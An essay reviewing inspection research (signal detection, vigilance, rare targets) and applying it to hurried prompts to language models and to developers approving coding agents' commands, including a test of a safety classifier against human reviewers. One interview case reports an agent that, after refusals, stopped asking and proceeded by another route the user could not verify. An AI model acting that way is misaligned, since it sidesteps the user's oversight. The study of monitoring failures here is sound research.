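An inspector can err by passing a defective item, called a *miss*, or by rejecting a good one, called a *false alarm*. Catching a defective item is a *hit*. Signal detection theory separates how well inspectors can see defects from how much evidence they want before rejecting an item. CREATE (2022), a research centre that proposes using the theory in aviation security, traces it to radar work in the Second World War.

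The theory assumes that each item gives the inspector an impression of how suspicious it looks. For good items, these impressions follow a bell curve centred on −d′/2. For defective items, they follow a bell curve of the same width centred on +d′/2. The distance between the centres, d′, is the inspector's *sensitivity*. The inspector rejects every item whose impression exceeds a threshold c, the *criterion*. It follows that

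hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| Inspector | d′ | c | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| Wants more evidence | 2 | 1 | 50% | 2% |
| Sees less well | 1.5 | 0 | 77% | 23% |

The inspector who wants more evidence can see defects as well as the baseline inspector, so a manager could recover the lost hits by changing the instructions or the penalty for a wrong rejection. These changes would do little for the inspector who sees less well. To get back to 84% hits with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.5, that person would need a criterion of −0.25 and would then reject 31% of good items. Better lighting, more training or rest might raise sensitivity. Misses rise in both cases, so choosing between these remedies also requires counting false alarms, which fall when an inspector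 wants more evidence and rise when an inspector sees less well.

The best criterion depends on the share of items that are defective, p, and on the cost of each error:

best c = (1/d′) · ln[(1 − p) · cost of a false alarm / (p · cost of a miss)]

If 1% of items are defective, d′ is 2 and both errors are equally serious, the best criterion is 2.3. The inspector would then catch only 10% of defects but make the fewest mistakes overall, because there are 99 good items for every bad one. If a miss is 99 times as serious as a false alarm, the best criterion is 0 again. CREATE calls the choice of tradeoff "an inherently subjective value judgment".

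### From Mackworth's clock to the baggage line

Radar also produced the first evidence of the vigilance decrement. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recount that wartime operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. Mackworth reproduced the problem in a 1948 experiment in which Royal Air Force observers watched a clock hand for two hours and had to notice when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended limiting such work to 30 minutes.

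Researchers still disagree about the cause. One theory is that sustained attention uses up a limited resource, which should do most harm when there is a lot to look at. Another is that people get bored, which should do most harm when there is little to look at. A third, published by Rubinstein in 2020, is that people save effort by working faster and answering "nothing there" more often. Using up a resource should lower d′, while saving effort should mostly raise c. Laboratory studies of long watches have found both changes.

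*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) compared these theories at an international airport. European rules let screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes before a break or a change of task. For four months, 22 screeners worked for up to 60 minutes at a time, while 19 others kept to about 20. The two groups caught almost the same share of fake threats, 85.5% and 85.7%.

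Within the longer sessions, the hit rate fell over time only when screeners were handling many images per minute. The study's regression implies a drop from about 84% to 81% for one extra standard deviation of time on task when load is one standard deviation above average. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez that found a larger drop at high load, from 94% to 87% over half an hour.

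Boredom doesn't fit the results well, because it would predict the steepest decline when few bags came. Resource depletion doesn't fit well either, because screeners became faster and rejected fewer bags over time. Buser and colleagues therefore favour the effort-saving theory. They couldn't rule out that d′ also fell, because the airport's data showed which bags screeners rejected but not whether each bag contained something prohibited.

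The study's measure of load is also ambiguous. It is the number of images a screener analysed per minute, which depends on both the queue and how fast the screener chose to work. Some high-load sessions may therefore reflect hasty screeners rather than busy queues. Screeners in the long-session group could also stop when they felt tired, which would have kept some of their worst minutes out of the data.

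Night work made little difference to screeners' accuracy at a larger airport. Riz à Porta, Michel and colleagues, in *Night work, circadian rhythm, and cognitive performance*, analysed about four million decisions by 1,437 screeners. The hit rate averaged 95% and did not differ significantly between night, early-morning and standard morning shifts. The false-alarm rate averaged 14%, and was 0.31 percentage points higher on night shifts and 0.45 points higher on early-morning shifts than on standard morning shifts. If the hit rate is unchanged, d′ falls by about 0.02 at most.

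These screeners usually changed position after about 20 minutes and often worked similar shifts several days in a row. A single night shift after a week of day shifts could harm performance more. In a laboratory study that Riz à Porta and colleagues cite, one simulated night shift raised false alarms by a relative 16%, compared with 2% at the airport.

The mammogram readers in Taylor-Phillips and colleagues' study also became stricter as they went on, needing stronger evidence to recall a patient, without a clear change in d′ or in the number of cancers they found. A Norwegian study cited in the same paper found a 19% fall in false recalls over the first 100 cases, but also about 5% fewer cancers detected. A change in criterion could explain both results, because an inspector who already rejects very little loses more hits by becoming stricter. With d′ = 2, moving c from −1 to −0.5 lowers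 hits from 98% to 93%, while moving it from 0.5 to 1 lowers them from 69% to 50%.

Breaks also seem to affect the criterion, so rest can change an inspector's decisions even if it doesn't change what the inspector can see. The mammogram readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of a session after at least eight hours away, and 4.7% when the analysis included breaks as short as 20 minutes.

### Time to search

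Mackworth's observers knew where to look, but a factory inspector has to find a flaw before deciding whether it is bad enough to reject. Colin Drury, who studied industrial inspection, combined these two steps in a model in 1975. According to *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, the model was tested on hits and false alarms from 11 data sets, and its correlation with the data exceeded 0.8 in all but one case.

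If an inspector's gaze wanders at random over an item, the chance of having found a flaw after t seconds is 1 − exp(−t/τ), where τ is the average time needed to find it. If τ is 4 seconds, an inspector with 8 seconds per item finds 86% of flaws and one with 4 seconds finds 63%. If both reject the item for 84% of the flaws they find, they catch 73% and 53% of all flaws. The difference comes entirely from flaws the hurried inspector never looked at, which a stricter or more lenient rejection criterion would not affect.

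See and colleagues note that too little time leads inspectors to miss defects and too much leads them to raise false alarms, presumably because a slow inspector examines more harmless marks.

Stopping early can also distort the measures of signal detection theory. Suppose every item has one mark to judge, and an inspector with d′ = 2 and c = 0 leaves 40% of the marks unexamined. Overall, the inspector has about 50% hits and 10% false alarms. The formulas would give a d′ of 1.3 and a c of 0.65, as if the inspector both saw less well and wanted more evidence, although the right remedy would be more time.

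*Visual inspection* (2012), a Sandia National Laboratories literature review by Judi See, found that error rates of 20% to 30% are common in real inspection, that misses are more frequent than false alarms, and that no defect is detected by every inspector (summarized in See, 2014, *Visual Inspection Reliability Study*). In early results from See's own experiment, in which inspectors judged small foil tabs for safety-critical components, accuracy ranged from about 10% to 90% depending on the type of defect.

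See and colleagues trace the 20–30% figure to work by Drury and Fox from 1975, and it is not an estimate of the effect of fatigue. Shift length and pacing are only two of the 40 factors they list as affecting inspection, along with others such as lighting and social pressure. They also cite a recommended limit of two hours for continuous inspection, six times the European limit for baggage screeners, which suggests there is little agreement on when fatigue starts to matter.

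### When defects are rare

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search pictures somewhat like those baggage screeners see. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The researchers proposed that people give up each search sooner after seeing many pictures without a target.

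Fleck and Mitroff offered a different explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. They suspected that people often saw the rare target just after pressing the key for "nothing there". They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among toys, fruit, clothes and birds, and gave half of them an extra key to reverse their previous answer.

| Pictures with a tool | Misses without the extra key | Misses with the extra key |
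|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

People with the extra key initially missed 27% of the rarest targets, then corrected about 60% of those misses. This is good evidence that many misses were hasty key presses. Fleck and Mitroff's further conclusion, that rarity has no effect on misses when people can correct themselves, is too strong. Even with corrections, misses rose from 4% to 10% as targets became rarer, and a group of ten people could easily be too small to show that such a rise is real.

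In the same data, the group averages without the extra key give a d′ of about 3.7 at all three frequencies, while c rises from 0.6 to 1.0 and then 1.4. These values suggest that people only became more cautious about saying "tool". But signal detection theory can't distinguish a person who wants more evidence from one who presses the wrong key too soon, because both produce the same hits and false alarms.

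Later studies suggest that haste is only part of the explanation. Schneier's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* quotes research in which 98% of simulated bags contained a target. False alarms rose, as they would if people had relaxed their criterion for answering "present", but people did not give that answer any faster. People also look at fewer objects in each picture when targets are rarer, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, and a correction key can't help them with an object they never looked at.

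The effect has also been hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce it, including making people answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. Detection improved only when people were given short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much stronger evidence before reporting one (a criterion shift of 1.80 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) did not reliably change. The true shift is probably smaller, since small studies tended to report larger shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. The shift was also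 larger when people were told after every picture whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that no target was present. Many inspectors get little immediate feedback at work, so the effect may be smaller there than in laboratory studies.

A d′ that stays flat as people become stricter may also hide a slight loss of sensitivity. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, point to evidence for a measure in which the two bell curves have different widths, with impressions of threats about 1.7 times as spread out as impressions of harmless bags. If so, the standard formula gives a higher d′ when a person only becomes stricter. For example, if the centres of the curves are 3 units apart and the person reduces false alarms from 16% to 2%, d′ rises from 2.2 to 2.6.

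Professionals are also susceptible to the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies showing it in American airport screeners and trained radiologists, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. A particular defect can be rare even when defects in general are not. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) analysed a game in which players search bags for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

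These experiments varied how often targets appeared, not how tired people were. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between studies with and without time limits, but the tasks with short limits may have been easier, which could have masked a difference. Hurry might still make the effect worse, since it can make people stop searching early, as rare targets can.

### Inspectors who label and review

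A factory can train a model on photographs of its products, labeled with its inspectors' past decisions. The model then learns the inspectors' criterion along with their knowledge of defects. Suppose 200 of 10,000 items are defective and the inspectors have a d′ of 2. The table shows the labels they would produce at two criteria.

| Criterion | Defects labelled "defect" | Good items labelled "defect" | Correct labels |
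|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 168 | 1,555 | 84% |
| c = 1 | 100 | 223 | 97% |

A developer who compared the two sets on accuracy would choose the one with half the defects labeled as good. If inspectors become stricter during a shift about what they call a defect, their later labels could seem more accurate than their earlier ones but be worse for training a model to find defects.

Rechecking only rejected items can leave label errors that are mostly misses. Airport staff search rejected bags by hand, which identifies false alarms, but they do not normally open the bags that pass. Data corrected this way would contain few false alarms and nearly all the original misses. Fake threats help measure misses because the correct answer is known. A factory could similarly add known defects to the line to estimate how many defects its inspectors miss at each hour of the shift.

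AI also makes defects more or less common among the items a reviewer sees, depending on which items it removes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 items are defective.

| What the AI removes | Good items left | Defects left | Share defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9,900 | 100 | 1% |
| 90% of good items and 5% of defects | 990 | 95 | 8.8% |
| 90% of defects | 9,900 | 10 | 0.1% |

An AI model that clears easy good items makes defects more common among the items left for the reviewer. This should reduce the rare-target effect, but nobody checks any defects the model clears by mistake. A model that rejects obvious defects makes the remaining ones rarer, for example one in a thousand items. People who approve a coding agent's commands have a similar task, because dangerous commands are rare. In both inspection cases, the remaining items are probably harder to judge, so reviewers may also become worse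 at telling defects from good items (a lower d′). A factory can't assume that inspectors will keep the hit rate they had before it introduced the AI. If developers later retrain the model on these reviewers' decisions, the new labels will also reflect the changed mix of items.

See and colleagues warn that automation can turn an active inspector into a passive monitor, which may worsen the vigilance decrement. They also cite a 1993 study by Hou, Lin and Drury in which people and computers together typically did better than either alone. Both could be true if this advantage shrinks over a shift, but the airport studies of time on task and night work did not test this.

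In the laboratory study *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave people either 5 or 10 seconds per bag and provided an automated aid on half the trials. Participants had to uncover each image with the mouse, which recorded how much of it they had seen before deciding. If professional screeners did this for a full shift with a realistic share of threats, researchers could see whether people using the aid gradually search less of each bag or search just as much and judge it differently.

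## Hurried and incomplete prompts to language models

A chatbot's only information about a problem is usually what the user types, so the user's fatigue or hurry can affect the input directly. An airport scanner, by contrast, produces the same image of a bag however tired the screener is. The chatbot user is also both operator and reviewer, writing the prompt and reading the answer, often within the same minute.

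Tiredness or hurry can make a model's answers worse through users' prompts only if tired or hurried people write different prompts and those differences change the answers. The two effects multiply. Suppose a vague prompt lowers a model's accuracy by 20 percentage points, and people write vague prompts 30% of the time when rested and 40% of the time when tired. Tiredness then lowers average accuracy by only 2 points.

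Good evidence shows that differences between prompts can change a model's answers, though it comes mostly from experiments in which researchers rewrote or split up the prompts themselves. Hardly any evidence shows whether tired people write different prompts, and none of the main studies measured tiredness or compared rushed people with unrushed ones.

### The same symptoms in a different tone

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite patients' questions without changing the medical facts. One version made the patient sound unsure, with words like "maybe" and "kind of". Another made the patient more expressive, with words like "wow" and "really". A third swapped the patient's gender, and a fourth removed it. Four language models and 36 medical students then decided whether each patient could manage at home, whether they needed to see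 someone in person, and whether they needed a test, referral or other resource.

The paper concludes that the models were more sensitive to style and gender than the students were. One of its measures, mutual information, is high when a reader's answer to the original case predicts the same reader's answer to the rewritten one. The students scored higher, which the paper interprets as greater stability. But mutual information is also lower when answers vary less, and the models almost always recommended further resources and almost never recommended managing at home. A model that recommends tests in 98% of cases and never changes its answer scores only 0.14 bits. Students who recommend tests half the time and change their answers in one case out of five score 0.28. The students could therefore score higher while being less stable.

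Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in a later benchmark, *Sense and Sensitivity*, by comparing accuracy. They asked five models and ten qualified physicians the same three questions, and counted the majority vote of three physicians as the correct answer for each original case. GPT-4o scored 91.7% on the original cases and the physicians scored 90.5%. The expressive rewrite lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. MedGemma-27B, a medical model with the lowest accuracy on the original cases, lost at most 3.6 points on any rewrite.

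The physicians' accuracy fell much less than GPT-4o's when the tone changed, even though the scoring alone should have lowered it a little. On the original cases, each physician's vote apparently helped to set the majority that it was scored against. Other physicians read the rewritten versions, and their votes did not count towards the correct answer. If three people flipped coins, each would match the group's majority 75% of the time, while a fourth person flipping a coin would match it 50% of the time.

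A rewrite can also accidentally change the medical content, since a very anxious tone might itself be a reason to see a doctor. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the four rewrites.

| Reader | All three questions | Worst question |
|---|---|---|
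| Physicians | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 | −3.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 | −4.6 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 | −16.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 | −19.5 |

The physicians' result is close to zero because the researchers selected cases on which the physicians had not changed their minds, so it is less informative than the models' results. The average drop was about ten times as large for the worst model as for the best, so a hospital can't assume its own model will behave like the one in a published test.

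These rewrites imitate hurry poorly because they add words and keep every symptom, whereas a hurried patient is more likely to leave symptoms out. The models are also old, with none newer than 2025. Still, the benchmark shows that wording alone can change an answer. The earlier experiment on copied hospital notes found no detectable effect of rewording, perhaps because it scored whole summaries rather than yes-or-no recommendations, which can flip in borderline cases.

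Another MedPerturb result may be more relevant to short prompts. When an AI turned the cases into conversations or summaries, the students recommended fewer resources and more care at home, while the models' recommendations did not shift. MedPerturb warns that these formats can hide or play down clinical information.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People in a hurry may send a request before they have thought it through and add the details later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 models on such requests. For each of six tasks, such as writing code or solving school maths problems, they split around 100 complete instructions into pieces. Another language model then played the user and revealed at most one piece per message.

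In one of the maths problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he will take to have 60. Eight melt each hour, which leaves 12, so the answer is five hours. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will get three hours. It should correct itself after the user adds that detail, but the models in the study often relied too heavily on their early answers.

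Average performance fell from 90% with complete instructions to 65% when the instructions were split across messages. Scores fell even when there were only two messages, and even though the scoring rule favoured longer conversations by letting a model answer after every message and crediting its best attempt. The paper also gives the average drop as 39%, although a fall from 90% to 65% is a relative drop of 28%. The larger figure is probably an average of the relative drops for each model and task.

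Most of the drop in performance came from inconsistency. The researchers ran each conversation ten times. Scores at the 90th percentile dropped by 15%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. A user who gets a good answer to a piecemeal request may therefore just have been lucky.

The simulated user always supplied every detail in the end, but a real user in a hurry might never mention that the snowballs melt. The experiment measures how much performance drops when information arrives late, and it would drop further if the information never arrived. Laban and Hayashi (2025) warn in the preprint that the simulated conversations are not representative of real ones and probably underestimate the drop.

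Newer models do somewhat better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes a repeat of the test by Laban's team on models from GPT-5 onward. The drop shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. The headline presents 33% as a maximum, but the comparison with 39% suggests it is an average. *TurnWise* (2026) also found that GPT-5 Chat did worse over several turns than in a single turn.

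The problem doesn't seem inevitable, though. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that look up documents before answering, and at least one model kept nearly all its single-turn performance. Of the others, some lost accuracy as soon as the question became a set of conversational clues, while some found the right documents but did not use them properly across turns. With some retrieval methods, combining the whole conversation into one request removed the gap. Laban's team similarly advises users to have the model summarise all the requests so far and to start a new conversation with the summary. Software could do this automatically for people too busy to do it themselves.

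### Missing details and misread answers

Simulated users also can't misunderstand an answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Oxford with 1,298 members of the public. Participants read medical scenarios and had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do next. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used any other source they liked.

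The models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average when given the full scenarios directly. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than the control group.

In the transcripts, GPT-4o mentioned at least one relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations with participants. About 29 percentage points of accuracy were therefore lost because the model did not mention a relevant condition, and at least another 31 were lost between its mention and the participant's final answer. If participants rarely named a relevant condition that the model had not mentioned, they left about half of its correct suggestions out of their final answers.

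Missing information can explain only part of the first loss. Some participants left out symptoms, but others gave them late or in pieces, and the models sometimes misinterpreted what they received. The second loss happened when participants read the answers, which often suggested several conditions to choose from. A better prompt might have reduced that loss by producing a shorter list, but no prompt would have removed it.

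The participants were not ill or working to a deadline, and they had all the facts in front of them. Tired people might be worse at both writing prompts and reading answers, and hurry may also make them more likely to accept a wrong answer. The trial can't show how much worse, but it shows why a study of tired users should score the model's answer separately from the user's final decision. Otherwise, researchers could mistake poor reading for poor prompting.

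### Prompting fatigue

The phrase "prompting fatigue", which suggests direct evidence that people write worse prompts as they tire, comes from *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (Allu and Kagan, 2026). In that study, 362 people searched a catalogue of about 4,000 events in New York using ordinary filters, a chatbot or both. Some won tickets to the event they chose, which gave participants a reason to choose carefully. Participants with only the chatbot took 3.6 minutes on average, compared with 2.8 for those with filters, and were less satisfied with their choice.

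Allu and Kagan measured prompting fatigue by the share of a session people spent composing prompts and waiting for replies. Chatbot users spent 36.8% of the session this way, while filter users spent 2.6%. People who spent a larger share were also more likely to choose one of the first ten events they saw, with 72% of those who spent over 30% doing so, compared with 44% of those who spent less than 10%. The researchers suggest that these people had less patience left when they reached the results.

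That may be true, but a quick choice also automatically raises the share of time spent writing and waiting. For someone who spends one minute writing and waiting, the share is 67% if they pick an event after 30 seconds and 20% if they look through the results for four minutes. The person who chooses quickly may be worn out or may have found a good concert. In a separate analysis of chatbot users, which partly avoids this problem, each extra minute of writing and waiting raised the probability of a top-ten choice by 10 percentage points. But Allu and Kagan acknowledge that their data can't distinguish a fatigued person from one who sensibly stops because the rest of the list looks no better.

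The outcome in the main analysis is how far down the results people chose, so the experiment concerns the user much more as a reviewer than as an operator. The analysis does not include how tired people felt or whether their later prompts were worse than their earlier ones. A search of under four minutes is also very short compared with Mackworth's two-hour watches, in which performance dropped after half an hour.

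Data on real prompts show no decline in length over a short session. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,058 people who used chatbots for everyday tasks of their own choice, such as planning a trip. Their prompts had a median length of 13 tokens (words or word fragments), and the average length stayed roughly the same from turn to turn.

This is weak evidence against prompting fatigue. The whole study took about 20 minutes, and participants also had to note why they sent each message, which might have kept them attentive. Only long conversations contribute to the averages for later turns, so the averages could hide a decline if less patient people stopped early. Length is also a crude measure of quality, since a person can write 13 tokens and still leave out the most important fact.

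Repetition might be a better sign of hurry than prompt length is. *Repair as Representational Work* (Sato, 2026) examined a public log of a development manager's 195 prompts to an AI coding tool. Nine consecutive messages concerned one defect, a list selection that disappeared when the user clicked on a neighbouring panel. Seven were brief reports that it still didn't work, one described exactly when the failure happened, and the last reported that it was fixed. Only the specific description added new information, and it may not have led to the fix, which came three turns later.

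Those seven messages look like a tired person wrote them, but Sato's interpretation, that the writer had run out of ways to describe the defect, is equally possible. The messages might even be efficient if another attempt takes the user almost no time or effort. The log illustrates the pattern, but it covers only one person and includes no measure of fatigue, so it can't establish the cause.

### The missing experiment

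No published experiment seems to have varied people's sleep, time on task or deadlines and then measured the effect on both their prompts and the model's answers. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) combines language models with time limits, but it examines critical thinking rather than prompt quality.

In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could randomly assign people to a normal or short night's sleep, or to a generous or tight deadline, and give them problems with known answers to solve with a language model. They would save each person's first prompt, since the model's replies could influence later prompts, and run it several times through the same model, each time in a new conversation. Rested people could then read a sample of the answers, which would separate the effect of tiredness on writing prompts from its effect on reading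 answers.

Suppose the model answered 80% of rested people's prompts correctly and 75% of tired people's. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 1,100 prompts per group, or 110 people per group with ten problems each. The number needed would be higher in practice because prompts by the same person resemble each other. Researchers should also record which facts each prompt contained. If tired people left out more facts but the model's accuracy stayed the same, the model would be successfully filling in what was missing.

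Public logs could provide an easier first test. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents, containing more than 229,000 prompts. Developers agreed to publish these sessions, and the dataset links them to the code that people eventually kept. Researchers could compare each developer's prompts from early and late in the working day, and check how often the developer then had to correct the agent.

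To study the effect of a developer's time on task, researchers could compare the opening prompts of new sessions, grouped by how long the developer had already been working that day. Comparing early and late prompts within one session would be misleading, because the conversation gets longer as the developer works, and Laban's results suggest that models get worse in long conversations whatever the user's state. Using only opening prompts avoids this problem because the agent starts each session afresh. Even so, tasks later in the day might be harder, and developers who publish their sessions may not be typical.

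ThoughtTrace covers much shorter periods but, unusually, its participants wrote down why they sent their messages. In one example, a user asks a generic question about preparing for a trip, while their private note shows that they are an anxious, inexperienced international traveller. Researchers could count the relevant details that appear in the notes but not in the prompts, and see whether the count rises between a person's first and second tasks. Because the messages have timestamps, researchers could also check whether people who reply faster leave out more. Neither dataset records sleep or deadlines, so even a positive result would only justify running the experiment.

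### Clarifying questions

Incomplete prompts would do less harm, whatever their cause, if models asked for missing details instead of guessing. Coding agents rarely ask, according to Baumann and colleagues. Instead, developers correct or reject the agent's work, or report a failure, in 45.7% of turns, and interrupt the agent in another 4.5%.

Training can change this behaviour. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, started with five small models whose maths scores dropped by at least 31% when instructions arrived in pieces. They first trained each model to wait or ask when it lacked information. They then trained it to respond to a complete conversation as it would to the same information in a single message. They measured success by the share of the gap that training closed:

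recovery = (new score in pieces − old score in pieces) / (score in one message − old score in pieces)

For example, if a model scores 80% with everything in one message and 50% in pieces, and training raises the second score to 75%, the model has recovered 25 of the 30 lost points, or 83%. The five models recovered between 75% and 100% of the gap, with little loss of ability on ordinary single prompts. Some conversations also used up to 33% fewer tokens, so a model that waits can spare the user several premature answers.

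After only the first stage of training, the models too often asked for more information instead of answering. This would especially annoy hurried people, who might stop replying or type anything to end the questions. A careless reply could be worse than none, because the model would treat it as fact. The simulated users in Chen and colleagues' tests reliably supplied the missing information, so those tests can't show whether tired people would.

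*Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) compared the benefits and drawbacks of clarifying questions in a small study of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The tasks began with vague prompts such as "Plan a vacation in Europe".

| Type of prompt | Average score out of 8 | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Vague prompt | 5.67 | 1.00 |
| Model asks one to three questions first | 6.67 | 1.96 |
| User follows a checklist | 7.50 | 1.00 |

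The checklist covered the model's role or rules, the context and the format of the answer. It looks best on both measures, but the number of turns doesn't include the work of completing it, which is the sort of work a hurried person skips. The researchers also scored the answers themselves, knowing which type of prompt had produced each one. The benefit of questions varied by model. Questions raised Claude's average from 6.00 to 7.38, slightly above its checklist score, but Grok's only from 5.38 to 5.50, because its final answers sometimes strayed from the task.

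A model should ask a clarifying question when the answer is likely to change its response and a wrong response would be worse than the interruption. For example, it should ask whether a patient with a fever has a stiff neck, but it could choose the format of a holiday plan itself and state its assumption. Tired people may need these questions more because they leave out more information, but they may also find them harder to answer.

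Menus could reduce the effort of writing prompts. In Allu and Kagan's experiment, people with both filters and a chatbot took less time and valued their chosen event at $30.44 on average, compared with $24.97 for those with only the chatbot. One chatbot user searched for food events, which the catalogue did not contain. A visible list of categories would probably have prevented that search. A medical chatbot could show a short list of symptoms to tick before its first answer, so that a tired patient would only have to recognise symptoms rather than remember to mention them.

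## Approving a coding agent's commands, prompt after prompt

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, so one bad decision can destroy work before anyone notices. Many agents therefore ask for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the cautious original settings of the company's agent, which required approval for every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The agent shows the proposed action and waits for the developer to approve it, refuse it, or tell the agent to stop asking about actions of that type.

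Even an alert operator can find these prompts hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examines 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

A developer who approves a coding agent's command is both reviewing the agent and operating it, because the approval is also an input to the agent. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who work in software and surveyed 115. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals.

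Approvals can also have lasting effects, because some proposed systems learn from a developer's past decisions which actions to allow. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of a preference. Suppose a developer refuses 60% of file deletion requests when fresh and 30% when tired, and receives half of the requests in each state. The developer refuses 45% overall, so a system that copies the most common answer would approve every deletion.

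The main study of these approvals recorded how many prompts people had already answered, a rough measure of time on task, but did not measure how tired they were. The direct experimental evidence about hurry comes from puzzles rather than command approvals.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked with the agent in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

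The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%). Auto mode, a classifier that checks actions in place of the developer, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the command, which is enough to complete the table.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Using both checks would have caught 943 commands, only 6 more than auto mode alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They caught 6, so they did worst on the commands where a second check would have been most useful.

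Every swapped command was dangerous, so the experiment doesn't measure how often either check stops a safe one, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. At the software company Gusto, auto mode blocks something in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic takes this as evidence that auto mode works without slowing legitimate tasks, but doesn't say how many of the blocked actions were dangerous. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation that used deliberately ambiguous requests, found that auto mode missed significantly more than Anthropic had reported.

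The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't give the number of testers in each group, but the decline is unlikely to be chance. Even if only 100 testers had reached 50 prompts, there would have been about 5 refusals, well below the 17 expected at the early rate. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat, which suggests that the late commands weren't harder to recognise as dangerous.

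Anthropic's figures from ordinary use are weaker evidence of carelessness. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. But most commands are safe. If one in a thousand were dangerous, a reviewer who refused exactly those would approve 99.9%.

People also reject plans for reasons other than danger. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about why they intervene in an agent's work. The most common reason, which 65% gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A plan is a natural place to correct a misunderstanding, since it is often hard to tell the agent's overall direction from a single command.

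### Tired, or used to the prompts

Researchers call it *approval fatigue* when people stop paying attention to requests after approving many of them. Despite the name, people can do this without being tired. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar distinction for warnings in medical software, which clinicians might ignore because they have too much work or their work is too complex, or because they have seen the same warning too often.

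Habit alone could explain the testers' decline. After approving 50 harmless prompts, even a well-rested person may approve the next one without reading it. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Wu and colleagues' results also suggest that people treat prompts differently from other work. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. Fatigue alone doesn't explain why someone would read code closely but click through prompts, though these are self-reports and the person might do the two at different times of day.

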